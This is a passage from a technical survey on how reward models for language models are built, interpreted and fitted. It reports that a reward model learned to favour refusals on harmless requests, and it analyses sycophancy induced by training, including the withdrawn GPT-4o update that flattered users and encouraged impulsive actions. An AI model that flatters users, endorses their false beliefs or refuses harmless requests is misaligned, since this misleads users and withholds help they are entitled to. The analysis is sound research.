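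A rubric can also apply the same criteria to every prompt. *ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) started with 100 safety rules and selected ten with GPT-4's help. One of the ten is that a response should not stereotype people by race, gender or sexual orientation. Llama3-70B-Instruct rated the responses in about 70,000 pairs on all ten rules, and a smaller model learned to predict the ratings.

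To combine the ten scores, Li and colleagues use the *entropy* of each rule's ratings, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the share of responses that received each rating. The entropy is zero if every response gets the same rating, and highest if all ratings are equally common. Rule k gets the weight

w_k = exp(−H_k/2) / Σ_j exp(−H_j/2)

A rule whose entropy is lower by 1 therefore gets about 65% more weight. Rules with higher entropy get less weight because they were worse at identifying the response people preferred. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on one dataset and −0.96 on another, though there were only ten rules.

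On RewardBench's safety tasks, the entropy weights scored 88.5 and equal weights 85.5. Nearly all of this gain came from one of the five tasks, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. With a different starting model the gain was larger, from 77.7 to 83.1. (ArmoRM scored 92.2 in RewardBench's safety category.)

Entropy is a doubtful measure of reliability in general. A rule that gives every response 4 out of 5 has zero entropy and would get the largest weight, but it can't distinguish any two responses. A perfect yes-or-no rule, applied to pairs with one good and one bad response, gives each rating half the time and so has the highest entropy possible with two ratings. Li and colleagues prove that training gives almost no weight to a "maximally entropic" rule, by which they mean one that doesn't rate better responses higher than worse ones. Their proof is therefore about uninformative rules,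 which need not have high entropy.

### Features inside the reward model

The score of an explicit reward model, u · h(x, y), is already an exact weighted sum of the coordinates of its last hidden layer. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 4,096 of these coordinates, but a single one usually has no meaning that a person could name.

Even when a reward is split exactly into a sum of contributions, the largest ones may not show what causes a high score. Nadaf split the final embedding of Skywork-Reward, an open reward model, into contributions from 64 components of the network. For one pair of responses that differed in helpfulness, a last-layer component contributed the most to the difference in reward, 5.6 points. Nadaf then replaced each component's activations with those from the other response. Replacing a first-layer component changed the reward by 30.3 points, while replacing the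 large contributors in the last layers had almost no effect. Across the 64 components, the rank correlation between contribution and the effect of replacement was −0.45. The correlation was closer to zero for the pairs that differed in correctness and safety, but Nadaf used only one pair for each quality.

A *sparse autoencoder* tries to make the hidden layer easier to interpret. It approximates h as a combination of a large number of learned directions, only a few of which are active for any one text:

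h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here f_i is the strength of feature i, d_i is its direction, and b is a constant. Multiplying both sides by u gives

u · h ≈ u · b + f₁(u · d₁) + f₂(u · d₂) + …

The weight on feature i is therefore u · d_i, which we can calculate without running the model on any text. The sum is approximate because the autoencoder loses some information.

The features don't come with names. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a common way to name them: collect the texts that activate a feature and ask GPT-4o what they have in common. One feature responded to calculations and programming, and another to privacy, respect and responsible communication. *SparseRM* (2025) picks out the features most useful for judging answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. It counts four of the top ten as directly about whether a statement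 is correct. The descriptions in the list include "WRONG, untrue remarks", joking, and concluding statements.

The features' names are guesses based on example texts, and a name that fits the examples may not fit other texts that activate the feature. It is also unclear how many features would need names. Nadaf proposes checking whether a small number of features accounts for most of the reward, but has not yet done so.

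### Readability, coverage and accuracy

| Source of the features | Can a person read them? | What they cover | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed properties | Yes | A few surface properties | 83% on HH-RLHF, together with a text model |
| Rated attributes | Yes, if the raters' instructions are known | Whatever the raters had to score | 89.0 on RewardBench |
| Rubric criteria | Yes | Whatever the rubric lists | 88.5 on RewardBench's safety tasks |
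| Sparse autoencoder | Only as far as the guessed names are right | Most of the hidden layer | Not comparable |
| Last hidden layer | No | Everything that affects the reward | 83.6 on RewardBench, for the 8B model on which ArmoRM is built |

The accuracy figures come from different tests, so most can't be compared with each other. They also measure only how well the total reward predicts which response is better, and it can predict this well even if some of its features don't measure what their names suggest.

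### Does a "safety" score measure safety?

RewardBench's safety tasks include dangerous requests that a model should refuse and harmless requests that only sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Li and colleagues trained an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model on their safety comparisons. On one set of dangerous requests, it scored the refusal higher 99.3% of the time. On the harmless requests, it scored the helpful answer higher only 13.6% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The model had apparently learned to reward refusals, so testing it only on dangerous requests would make its score look like an excellent measure of safety.

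The ten-rule reward did much better on the harmless requests, at 72.4%, and still scored 98.1% on the dangerous ones. Part of this improvement came from starting from a better model, since a Bradley-Terry model based on the same existing reward model scored 60.0% on the harmless requests. GPT-4o, used as a judge without special training, scored 95.6%.

ArmoRM's BeaverTails head could have a similar problem if its training data labelled nearly all refusals safe. A head can also receive text to which its name doesn't apply. In an example that Wang and colleagues published with the model, a user asks for synonyms of "beautiful" and gets a list of nine words. The largest weight, 0.20, is on the head for code complexity, although neither the question nor the answer contains code. The head's score for the list may well be useful, but it can't measure code complexity.

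How often a head gives the higher score to the response people prefer can be a very misleading test of whether it measures the feature it is named after. Suppose people care only about correctness, and correctness and agreement follow a joint normal distribution with an invented correlation of −0.3. The more correct of two answers to the same prompt then also ranks higher on agreement with probability ½ + arcsin(−0.3)/π, or about 40%. A head that measured agreement perfectly would therefore pick the preferred answer only 40% of the time and look worse than chance. A head called "correctness" that really measured length, which has a correlation of 0.2 with correctness, would pick it 56% of the time and look slightly informative.

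A fairer test uses pairs of outputs that differ in the property being measured and are otherwise as similar as possible. To test whether a head measures agreement, for example, we should compare its scores with ratings of agreement and check that the scores don't change when only length changes.

### Probing

*Probing* tests whether a reward model's hidden layer contains information about a property. The experimenter freezes the reward model and trains a simple classifier on h(x, y) to predict a label, such as "correct" or "incorrect". If a linear classifier does well on new examples, the classes are *linearly separable* to that extent, which means that a flat boundary in the space of activations separates most of them. (A property can also be present in a form that a linear classifier would miss.)

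Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, probed a range of reward models by training classifiers for six properties. The labels for harmlessness came from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, and those for the other five properties came from HelpSteer's ratings. Each classifier had about 10,000 to 15,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples. The easy version of the task had two classes for each property, and the hard version added an intermediate class.

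Wang and colleagues built ArmoRM on FsfairX, one of the reward models tested. ArmoRM's heads are linear functions of FsfairX's frozen hidden layer, so these results give a rough idea of how much information is available to the heads.

| Property | FsfairX, two classes | FsfairX, three classes | Llama-3-8B-Instruct baseline, two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 83.2% | 81.4% | 77.1% |
| Helpfulness | 66.0% | 67.7% | 63.2% |
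| Correctness | 69.8% | 44.9% | 61.8% |
| Coherence | 68.8% | 69.0% | 62.8% |
| Complexity | 90.8% | 58.4% | 87.6% |
| Verbosity | 79.5% | 62.9% | 78.3% |

The classifier does well on harmlessness with either two or three classes. It looks much weaker on correctness, where it is wrong on three in ten responses with two classes and on more than half with three. A linear head for correctness on the same hidden layer would probably make many mistakes too, although Wang and colleagues trained theirs differently.

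The 90.8% score for complexity is less impressive than it looks. Nine of the sixteen models in Huo and colleagues' main results score between 90.7% and 91.1%, despite large differences in size and training. This would happen if about 91% of the test responses had the same label and the classifiers nearly always chose it. The distribution of labels may also explain why helpfulness and coherence are slightly easier to predict with three classes than with two.

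Huo and colleagues also trained ten reward models and used each to train a language model. For every property, probing accuracy correlated above 0.8 with how often the language model won comparisons on that property. This is encouraging, but the reward models differed mainly in how much training data they had (50,000 to 400,000 comparisons), so more data could have improved both the probing accuracy and the language models without one causing the other.

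Another experiment by Huo and colleagues suggests that the six properties are incomplete. Some responses had hidden embeddings far from those of typical responses on all six. When the researchers ignored such responses during training, the language model's win rate rose from 57.3% to 62.5%, whereas ignoring the same number of randomly chosen responses gave 54.3%. Perhaps the reward model was less reliable on responses that the named properties describe poorly.

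A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but the reward may not depend on it. To test what the reward depends on, Nadaf found directions in the hidden activations for six concepts by contrasting texts that show a concept with texts that don't. In Skywork-Reward, the directions for confidence and hedging have cosines of 0.26 and 0.25 with the reward's weight vector, and adding either direction to the activations raises the reward. Confidence and hedging are nearly opposites, so the reward is unlikely to favour both. The two directions probably share some other property, such as general quality of writing.

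When Nadaf compared actual responses, Skywork-Reward gave sycophantic ones lower scores, although the agreement direction's cosine of 0.34, the highest of the six, might suggest that the model rewards sycophancy. The test used only two pairs, so it is weak evidence, but it is more direct than a cosine because it uses texts that differ in the behaviour itself.

### Rewriting one property

We can make many pairs of answers that differ in only one property by taking an answer and changing that property. If the score changes, that property should be the cause. Language models can do the rewriting, but they tend to change other things too. For example, a model asked to make an answer less agreeable might also correct its spelling.

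*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by rewriting each answer twice. A language model changes the property, then changes it back. The method compares these two rewrites and leaves out the original answer, so both texts being compared have been through the language model.

In an invented example, a reward model gives an agreeable answer 2.0 points. A rewrite removes the agreement, which lowers the score by 0.5, but also tidies the prose, which raises it by 0.4. The rewrite scores 1.9, so comparing it with the original gives agreement a value of only 0.1. A second rewrite restores the agreement and keeps the tidier prose, so it scores 2.4. The difference between the two rewrites is 0.5, the correct value. This method works only if the accidental changes affect both rewrites equally. If the second rewrite improved the prose further, the estimate would be too high.

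Reber and colleagues designed the method to measure how sensitive a reward model is to a property. The same method could test whether a labelled head measures the property it is named for. A safety head's scores should fall when we rewrite answers to be less safe, and stay the same when we shorten answers without changing their content.

### What a wrong label does to the meaning of a weight

If a developer calculates Σ from a head's actual scores, the formula βΣw correctly predicts, for small β, how those scores will change, whatever they are called. But the developer would be wrong to treat a change in a score as the same change in the property it is named after.

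Suppose a head called "correctness" actually measures correctness plus half of length, both standardised, and the developer rewards only this head. The weights on correctness, agreement and length are then (1, 0, 0.5), not the (1, 0, 0) that the head's name suggests. With the covariance matrix from before, the effects per unit of β are as follows.

| Reward | Change in correctness | Change in agreement | Change in length |
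|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, as the name suggests | 1 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| The head's actual score | 1.1 | −0.25 | 0.7 |
| The same score minus 0.7 × length | 0.96 | −0.32 | 0 |

The answers get longer more than three times as fast as the developer expects. The head's correctness score rises by 1.45 when actual correctness rises by only 1.1, so a graph of the score during training would also exaggerate the improvement.

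The last row shows a correction that Wang and colleagues use in ArmoRM. They found that most of its heads correlated strongly with verbosity, so they subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from each head, choosing the multiple that makes the correlation zero. Here the multiple is 0.7, and the reward no longer changes length. But the adjusted score no longer measures correctness alone, because it has a weight of −0.2 on length, just enough to cancel the tendency of correct answers to be longer. ArmoRM also calculates the correlation across a fixed dataset, so a reward could still change the length of a particular model's answers to a particular prompt.

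When two heads measure nearly the same thing, their individual weights can be misleading. If the scores for helpfulness and correctness were always equal, the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, −2) would all give the same reward. The reward would rise with the correctness score even when the weight on correctness was 0 or −2.

In general, if each head's score is a linear combination of the real properties, the vector of scores is s = Mφ for some matrix M, and a reward v · s gives the properties the weights Mᵀv. Rewrite tests can estimate M, because changing one property and recording the change in every head's score gives one column of the matrix. For ArmoRM's 19 heads and the three properties in the example, M has 57 entries, but three sets of rewrites would be enough to estimate them.

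## How the weights are fitted, and how biased comparisons change behaviour

Once every answer has feature values, a developer can estimate the weights from people's choices between answers. If people tend to choose answers that agree with the user, the fitted reward may also favour agreement, and training on it can change the model's behaviour.

### Logistic regression on feature differences

For comparison i, let d_i be the feature vector of the answer the person chose minus that of the answer they rejected. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance of this choice is σ(w · d_i), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)) is the logistic function. The best-fitting weights make the recorded choices as likely as possible, which means that they maximise the log-likelihood

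log L(w) = −Σ log(1 + exp(−w · d_i))

This is *logistic regression*, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, with feature differences as the inputs. It needs no constant term, because swapping the two answers has to turn a 70% chance that the first is preferred into a 30% chance.

The gradient of the log-likelihood is

∇ log L(w) = Σ (1 − σ(w · d_i)) d_i

Each comparison moves the weights towards the features of the chosen answer, and the move is larger when the current weights gave that choice a lower probability. The log-likelihood is concave, so the search for the best weights can't get stuck at a worse local maximum. But if correct answers win every comparison, a larger weight on correctness always fits better, and the estimate grows without limit. A small penalty on large weights prevents this.

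In an invented example, users say they think Sydney is the capital of Australia, and raters compare one-word answers. "Sydney" beats "Melbourne" in 65 of 100 comparisons. Both answers are wrong, and only "Sydney" agrees with the user. If p is the predicted chance that the agreeing answer wins, the gradient is 65(1 − p) − 35p, which is zero when p = 0.65. The weight on agreement is therefore ln(65/35), or about 0.62. "Canberra" beats "Melbourne" in 80 of 100 comparisons. Neither agrees with the user, and only "Canberra" is correct, so the weight on correctness is ln(80/20), or about 1.39.

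### Testing whether the features add up

These two weights predict the results of comparisons that nobody has made yet.

| Comparison (invented) | Difference in reward | Chance that the first answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong and agreeing against wrong and disagreeing | 0.62 | 65% (observed) |
| Correct and disagreeing against wrong and disagreeing | 1.39 | 80% (observed) |
| Correct and disagreeing against wrong and agreeing | 1.39 − 0.62 = 0.77 | 68% (predicted) |
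| Correct and agreeing against wrong and disagreeing | 1.39 + 0.62 = 2.01 | 88% (predicted) |

Comparing the predictions with real choices tests whether the effects are additive. If "Canberra" beats "Sydney" much less often than the predicted 68% of the time, agreement has a larger effect when the competing answer is correct than when both answers are wrong.

The two predictions test different assumptions. Any Bradley-Terry reward for the three answers must give 68%, even if it isn't a weighted sum of features, because the gap between "Canberra" and "Sydney" is the difference between their leads over "Melbourne". If that prediction failed, it would count against the Bradley-Terry model itself. The 88% prediction, for users who rightly think the capital is Canberra, depends on the weighted sum, because neither set of counts included a correct answer that agreed with the user.

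A reliable test needs many comparisons. With 100 comparisons used to fit each weight, the 95% interval around the 68% prediction runs from about 53% to 80%. If "Canberra" beat "Sydney" in 55 of 100 comparisons, the shortfall would be 1.5 standard errors and could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 comparisons of each kind and the same percentages, the shortfall would be nearly five standard errors.

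There is some evidence that the effects of real features are not simply additive. Oprea and Bâra conclude that in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of paired replies, features such as length and toxicity have weak effects individually but that their interactions influence what a reward model learns.

### Held-out accuracy

Developers usually check a fitted reward by its *held-out accuracy*, the share of new comparisons in which the chosen answer gets the higher reward. The new comparisons should come from prompts that weren't used for fitting, because otherwise a flexible model can do well by memorising particular answers.

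Even a perfect model can't reach 100% accuracy if people disagree or are inconsistent. With equal numbers of the first three comparisons in the table, a model with the exact probabilities would be right only 71% of the time. A score of about 70% could therefore be poor or close to the best possible. Oprea and Bâra's text-only models had not reached the best possible accuracy, since adding four features made them more accurate.

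Held-out accuracy is also a weak test of the weights, because it depends only on which answer gets the higher reward. Reducing the invented weight on agreement from 0.62 to 0.1 doesn't change the ranking of any pair in the table, so accuracy stays the same, but it can reverse the predicted side effect. If correctness and agreement vary equally among the model's answers and have a correlation of −0.3, training with the original weights changes agreement in proportion to 0.62 − 0.3 × 1.39, or about +0.20. With the smaller weight, the figure is about −0.32. The log-likelihood of the held-out choices does differ between the two weights, because the reward model with the smaller weight predicts that the agreeing answer wins 52% of comparisons, when it actually wins 65%.

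### What the comparisons can't tell apart

Many datasets contain no answers like "Melbourne". If every user in the data is mistaken, and every answer either corrects the mistake or endorses it, then the correct answer is always the one that disagrees with the user. If the correct answer wins 68% of the time, that determines only the difference between the two weights, which is 0.77. The table shows three pairs of weights that fit such data equally well.

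| Weights on (correctness, agreement) | Lead of a correct answer when the user is wrong | Lead of a correct answer when the user is right |
|---|---|---|
| (1.39, 0.62) | 0.77 | 2.01 |
| (0.77, 0) | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| (0, −0.77) | 0.77 | −0.77 |

All three rewards train the model the same way when the user is wrong, but the last one also trains it to contradict the user when the user is right. In statistical terms, the weights are not *identifiable* from these data. Adding comparisons in which the user is right solves the problem here, because they determine the sum of the two weights.

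Leaving a feature out of the model causes different errors. Suppose people also like longer answers, with a weight of 0.2 for every ten words, and the correct answer is always twenty words longer than the incorrect one. Without a length feature, the extra 0.4 is added to the weight on correctness, which comes out as 1.79 instead of 1.39.

An omitted feature distorts the weights even if it is unrelated to the other features. Suppose the true weight on correctness is 2, and an unrecorded feature adds 2 to the correct answer's advantage in half of the comparisons and subtracts 2 in the other half. The correct answer wins 98% of the first half and 50% of the second, or 74% overall, so the fitted weight is about 1.05. If all the weights shrink by the same factor, the effect under a KL penalty is the same as that of a smaller β, but they may shrink by different factors.

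Robotics researchers have faced the same problem. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) notes that hand-coded features may be too limited to capture how a particular person likes to drive, and learns the features from people's choices instead. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) proposes asking people to compare individual features as well as whole objects. This gives direct information about each weight, but people may have no preference about a feature on its own. For example, someone may prefer a football to a basketball without caring about bounciness, colour or size.

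### Estimation error

Even when the weights are identifiable, the data may be too limited to estimate some of them precisely. In the invented example, the standard error of the agreement weight is about 0.21 with 100 relevant comparisons and 0.66 with ten. With ten, an estimate of 0.62 would be compatible with a true weight anywhere from about −0.7 to 1.9. Adding thousands of comparisons between answers that agree equally with the user would not improve this estimate.

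Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a general version. Let w* be the true weights, ŵ the fitted ones, k the number of features and n the number of comparisons. With probability at least 1 − δ,

(ŵ − w*)ᵀ Σ_D (ŵ − w*) ≤ C · (k + log(1/δ)) / n

Here Σ_D is the average of d_i d_iᵀ over the comparisons, which measures how much the compared answers differed in each direction of feature space. The bound requires the weights to be accurate in directions where the answers differed a lot, but it allows large errors in directions where they hardly differed, because those errors add almost nothing to the left-hand side. The constant C is larger when rewards can be far apart, since a comparison that one answer is nearly certain to win provides little information.

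Poor coverage of a direction matters less for small training steps if both answers in each pair are independent draws from the base policy. Σ_D is then about twice the feature covariance matrix Σ, so the policy's own answers hardly vary along a direction that the data cover poorly, and a small step can't move them far along it. If e = ŵ − w*, the error in the predicted change of any standardised feature is at most β√(eᵀΣe), which the bound limits. This guarantee fails if the comparisons use answers from other models, or if training pushes the policy towards answers it seldom gave before.

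Zhu and colleagues construct an example of the second case with four possible answers, in which always choosing the answer with the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 in expected true reward, however many comparisons there are. An answer that rarely appears in the data can get a high estimate by luck, and a policy that picks the highest estimate will then choose it. Their remedy, *pessimism*, is to score each answer by the lowest reward still consistent with the data. In the same problem, the loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

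They suggest that a KL penalty has a similar effect in practice, because it keeps the policy close to the answers the data cover. Their bound also implies that the next comparisons worth collecting are those between answers that differ in poorly covered directions. The proofs assume that the features are fixed and that the true reward is linear in them, but developers usually train the reward model's hidden layers along with its final weights.

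### Different weights for different people

Fitting one set of weights to everyone's choices describes an average person. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other, a model that always gives the more popular answer disappoints nearly half of them. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, give each person h a separate weight vector:

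r_h(x, y) = w_h · φ(x, y)

A network learns the features φ from many raters' comparisons while fitting a weight vector for each rater. For a new user h, the features stay fixed and only the weight vector w_h is fitted, again by logistic regression.

Barreto and colleagues also show that the number of raters matters more than the number of comparisons each one makes. With m raters making n comparisons each, the uncertainty about how well a model will do on the whole population depends on

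(1/m) · [(variation within a rater)/n + variation between raters]

More comparisons per rater reduce only the first term. If the variance is 1 within raters and 0.25 between them, the terms add up to 0.026 for a thousand comparisons split among ten raters, and to 0.00125 for one comparison from each of a thousand raters.

Barreto and colleagues created artificial users who liked or disliked each of 13 simple properties, such as length and the number of adverbs. The model was trained only on their choices and had to learn its own features. With ten comparisons from a new user, it predicted about 70% of that user's other choices. Refitting the last layer of an ordinary reward model worked no better than not adapting it at all, probably because its features were learned from pooled choices and had lost much of the information that distinguished users. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the same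 ten examples in the prompt, did no better than chance.

These users chose strictly according to a weighted sum, which favours a method that assumes users choose that way. In a more realistic test, existing reward models stood in for users, and the method matched or beat the alternatives in most cases. Neither test used the choices of individual people. The learned features have no names, so a user's weights don't directly show whether that user likes agreement.

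### When biased comparisons produce a biased reward

A positive weight on agreement doesn't necessarily make a model more sycophantic. When a user is wrong, an answer that agrees with them is also incorrect, so a heavier weight on correctness can outweigh the one on agreement. Shapira and colleagues derive the condition that determines whether sycophancy increases.

For a prompt x that conveys a false belief, they consider *mixed pairs*, which consist of an answer y₁ that endorses the belief and an answer y₀ that corrects it. Their measure of rater bias is the average log-odds that the endorsing answer wins:

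B(x) = E[log(P(y₁ preferred to y₀) / P(y₀ preferred to y₁))]

If people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and the data are unlimited, each log-odds equals the difference between the two rewards. B(x) is then exactly the average reward of endorsing answers minus the average reward of correcting ones. For weak training, the covariance formula gives the resulting change in the probability of agreement as

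β · p(1 − p) · B(x)

where p is the share of the base policy's answers that agree.

With the invented weights, B = 0.62 − 1.39 = −0.77. If half the base policy's answers agree with the mistaken user and β = 1, training lowers this share to 32%, even though the raters like agreement. But if the question is hard to check and the raters' weight on correctness is only 0.4, B is +0.22 and the share rises to 55%. The raters' preference for agreement is the same in both cases, but it does harm in the second because they are worse at recognising the truth.

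Counting wins can give the wrong sign for B. Suppose nine in ten endorsing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is dangerously wrong and wins only 1% of the time. Endorsing answers then win 54% of mixed pairs, but B is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so weak training makes agreement slightly less likely. Strong training can also favour corrections even when endorsing answers have the higher average reward. This happens if a few corrections earn far more reward than any endorsing answer, because those corrections dominate as β grows.

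Real choices may not fit the Bradley-Terry model at all. Shapira and colleagues give an example with four answers in which B is +0.32 but the best-fitting reward gives endorsing answers a slightly lower average, by 0.07. They prove that the reward must still favour agreement if

B(x) > ε / (δ(1 − δ))

Here ε is the model's average error in predicting the win probabilities of mixed pairs, and all true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. If the average error is two percentage points and the probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, B has to exceed 0.22.

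Balancing the opinions in a dataset doesn't remove this kind of bias. Raters may favour answers that agree with the user about a policy, whether the user supports or opposes it. B is then positive for both kinds of prompt, and the reward model can learn to reward agreement in general.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that the bias may arise because raters find agreement more supportive or because they share the user's mistake. Shared mistakes should be more common when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, so they conjecture, but did not test, that having other people judge would produce less sycophantic models.

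### The smallest correction

A developer who can't remove the bias from the data can subtract a penalty λ from the reward of every answer that endorses a false belief. Shapira and colleagues work out how large λ must be to stop training from increasing agreement.

Let m₁ be the average of exp(βr) over the base policy's endorsing answers, and m₀ the same average over its correcting ones. Training multiplies the odds of an endorsing answer by m₁/m₀, and the penalty multiplies m₁ by exp(−βλ). The odds stay where they were if exp(−βλ) · m₁ = m₀, so the smallest sufficient penalty is

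λ = (1/β) · log(m₁/m₀)

or zero if this is negative. In the earlier Sydney example with a weight of 2 on agreement, the false answer earned 2.4 and the true one 2.2. The penalty is 0.2, which makes the rewards equal and leaves both answers at 50%.

When rewards vary within each group, the penalty depends on β as well as on the average gap. Suppose endorsing answers receive a reward of 0 or 2 equally often, and all corrections receive 0.9. The average gap is 0.1, and the penalty is close to 0.1 when training is very weak. At β = 1 the penalty has to be about 0.53, because training favours the endorsing answers that receive 2.

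The corrected policy is no more sycophantic than the base policy on a given prompt. Among all policies that meet this condition, it has the smallest KL divergence from the policy that ordinary training would have produced. In this sense, the correction keeps as much of the training's other effects as possible. It changes only how probability is split between endorsing and correcting answers, and leaves the relative probabilities within each group as ordinary training set them. It doesn't make the model less sycophantic than it was before training.

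Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues also describe a single penalty that keeps average agreement from rising. Both versions need a reliable way to detect agreement and to recognise prompts that contain false beliefs. If those prompts can't be recognised, the penalty would also discourage the model from agreeing with users who are right. A policy can also learn to exploit a detector's mistakes, for example by endorsing a belief indirectly. Shapira and colleagues did not test the correction experimentally, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted a similar agreement signal and reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

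### Do real reward models favour agreement?

Shapira and colleagues tested three public reward models with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The prompts came from SycophancyEval, which adds user pressure to questions from TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and other datasets. In some prompts, the user suggests an answer but says they are "really not sure". In others, the user responds to the model's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

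For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate and correct any mistake. The supportive answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher for the "Are you sure?" prompts.

They then tested whether the sign of this gap predicts how behaviour changes. A different language model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, answered the prompts, and the reward model chose the best of N answers. As predicted, the share of sycophantic answers rose with N on prompts where the supportive answers had scored higher, and fell on the other prompts. The covariance formula alone does not guarantee this result, because the gap was calculated from answers that the Llama model did not write.

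However, the 30–40% figure may partly reflect style. Instructions to support the user can also make answers warmer, longer or more confident, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control for length or sentiment. Rewriting each answer to change only whether it agrees would give a cleaner estimate. Some of the prompts are also doubtful tests of sycophancy. In one, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, so there is no false belief to correct.

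The share of prompts with a gap also doesn't determine whether sycophancy rises on average. If 35% of prompts favour agreement and 65% favour correction, the overall change depends on the sizes of the gaps and on how often the model already agrees. Shapira and colleagues report that the same Llama model was more sycophantic after PPO training. This fits their account, but the result comes from one existing model, and they didn't vary its reward to see what caused the increase.

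### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the harm and began restoring the previous version the next day.

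OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers, and says that the relative weighting of these signals shapes the final behaviour. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably added to the sycophancy, because such feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

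A weighted sum shows how this could happen. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the main signal has a covariance of −0.2 with agreement, the feedback signal has a covariance of +0.3, and their weights add up to 1. With a weight of 0.3 on feedback, training lowers agreement slightly, and the change is proportional to 0.7 × (−0.2) + 0.3 × 0.3 = −0.05. With a weight of 0.5, training raises agreement by the same amount. The feedback signal can therefore reverse the effect on agreement even if it is useful overall.

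The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but together they may have "tipped the scales". Additive effects could also produce this. If the main signal contributes −0.2 to agreement and three changes contribute +0.1 each, any two of them leave agreement no higher than before, but all three raise it.

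OpenAI's checks before release did not prevent the problem. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but a small trial suggested that users liked it, and OpenAI released the update. Such trials judge a model partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users' liking for agreeable answers, which may have biased the reward, could therefore also have made the update look like an improvement.

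The case shows that a model can become noticeably more sycophantic after an update that its developer's tests and trial users had approved. It is weaker evidence that the feedback signal was the cause. OpenAI's account contains no weights, no measurements of how each signal varied with agreement, and no results from retraining the model without the new signal. OpenAI hedges its main claims with "we believe" and "may have", and reports that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases but that it has no evidence of a broad effect. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's first explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. This fits the later account but comes from the same company and adds no measurements. To separate the causes, OpenAI would have to train versions of the model with and without each change and compare how often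 they endorse users' mistakes.

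## How well measured side effects of training match the linear picture

Researchers can train an open model towards one behaviour and measure *spillover*, the change in a behaviour that training did not target. The linear model predicts a simple pattern in spillover.

### A symmetric table

For standardised features, under the first-order formula βΣw, rewarding only A raises A by β and changes B by β times their correlation. The change in B divided by the change in A therefore equals the correlation. This ratio doesn't depend on β, so it should be the same however hard the developer trains, as long as the steps are small.

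Suppose the developer trains a separate model for each feature and records the results in a table, with a row for each rewarded feature. If we divide each row by its *on-target* effect, the change in the rewarded feature, the table should be symmetric. In the invented example, rewarding correctness at β = 0.1 changes agreement by −0.03, and rewarding agreement at β = 0.2 changes correctness by −0.06. Dividing by the on-target effects of 0.1 and 0.2 gives −0.3 both times. Every entry should be between −1 and 1, and reversing a reward should reverse all its effects.

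These predictions assume that we measure both features on answers to the same prompts. Experiments often use different prompts for each behaviour, and then spillover can only come from the parameters that the prompts share. By the inner-product rule for gradients, equal small steps on A and on B each change the other behaviour by the same amount, so the table is symmetric before we divide by anything. Dividing by the on-target effects can make it asymmetric, because those effects depend on the lengths of the gradients. The two entries for a pair should still have the same sign. (Common optimisers such as Adam rescale each parameter's update separately, which can break even this rule.)

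### Following wrong hints

In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) compared a covariance with the measured change in a behaviour throughout training. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint, such as "Another person suggested D", but the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. In different runs, the hint was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time. To measure sycophancy, they asked 512 test questions with two different wrong hints and checked how much more often the model chose a wrong answer when the hint suggested it.

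For a model that starts by guessing evenly among the four options, following the hint has a covariance of 3/16 with being correct when the hint is right and −1/16 when it is wrong. If hints are right a share h of the time, the average covariance is (4h − 1)/16, which is positive when h is above 25%. Above that share, the linear model predicts that rewarding correctness will increase hint-following overall.

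In the experiment, models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint in the test. The sign of the averaged covariance matches this result, but the covariance for prompts with wrong hints is negative. A model that could adjust its answers to each prompt separately would therefore learn to ignore wrong hints. The trained models had to solve the problem to detect a wrong hint, and they seem to have learned the easier rule of following all hints.

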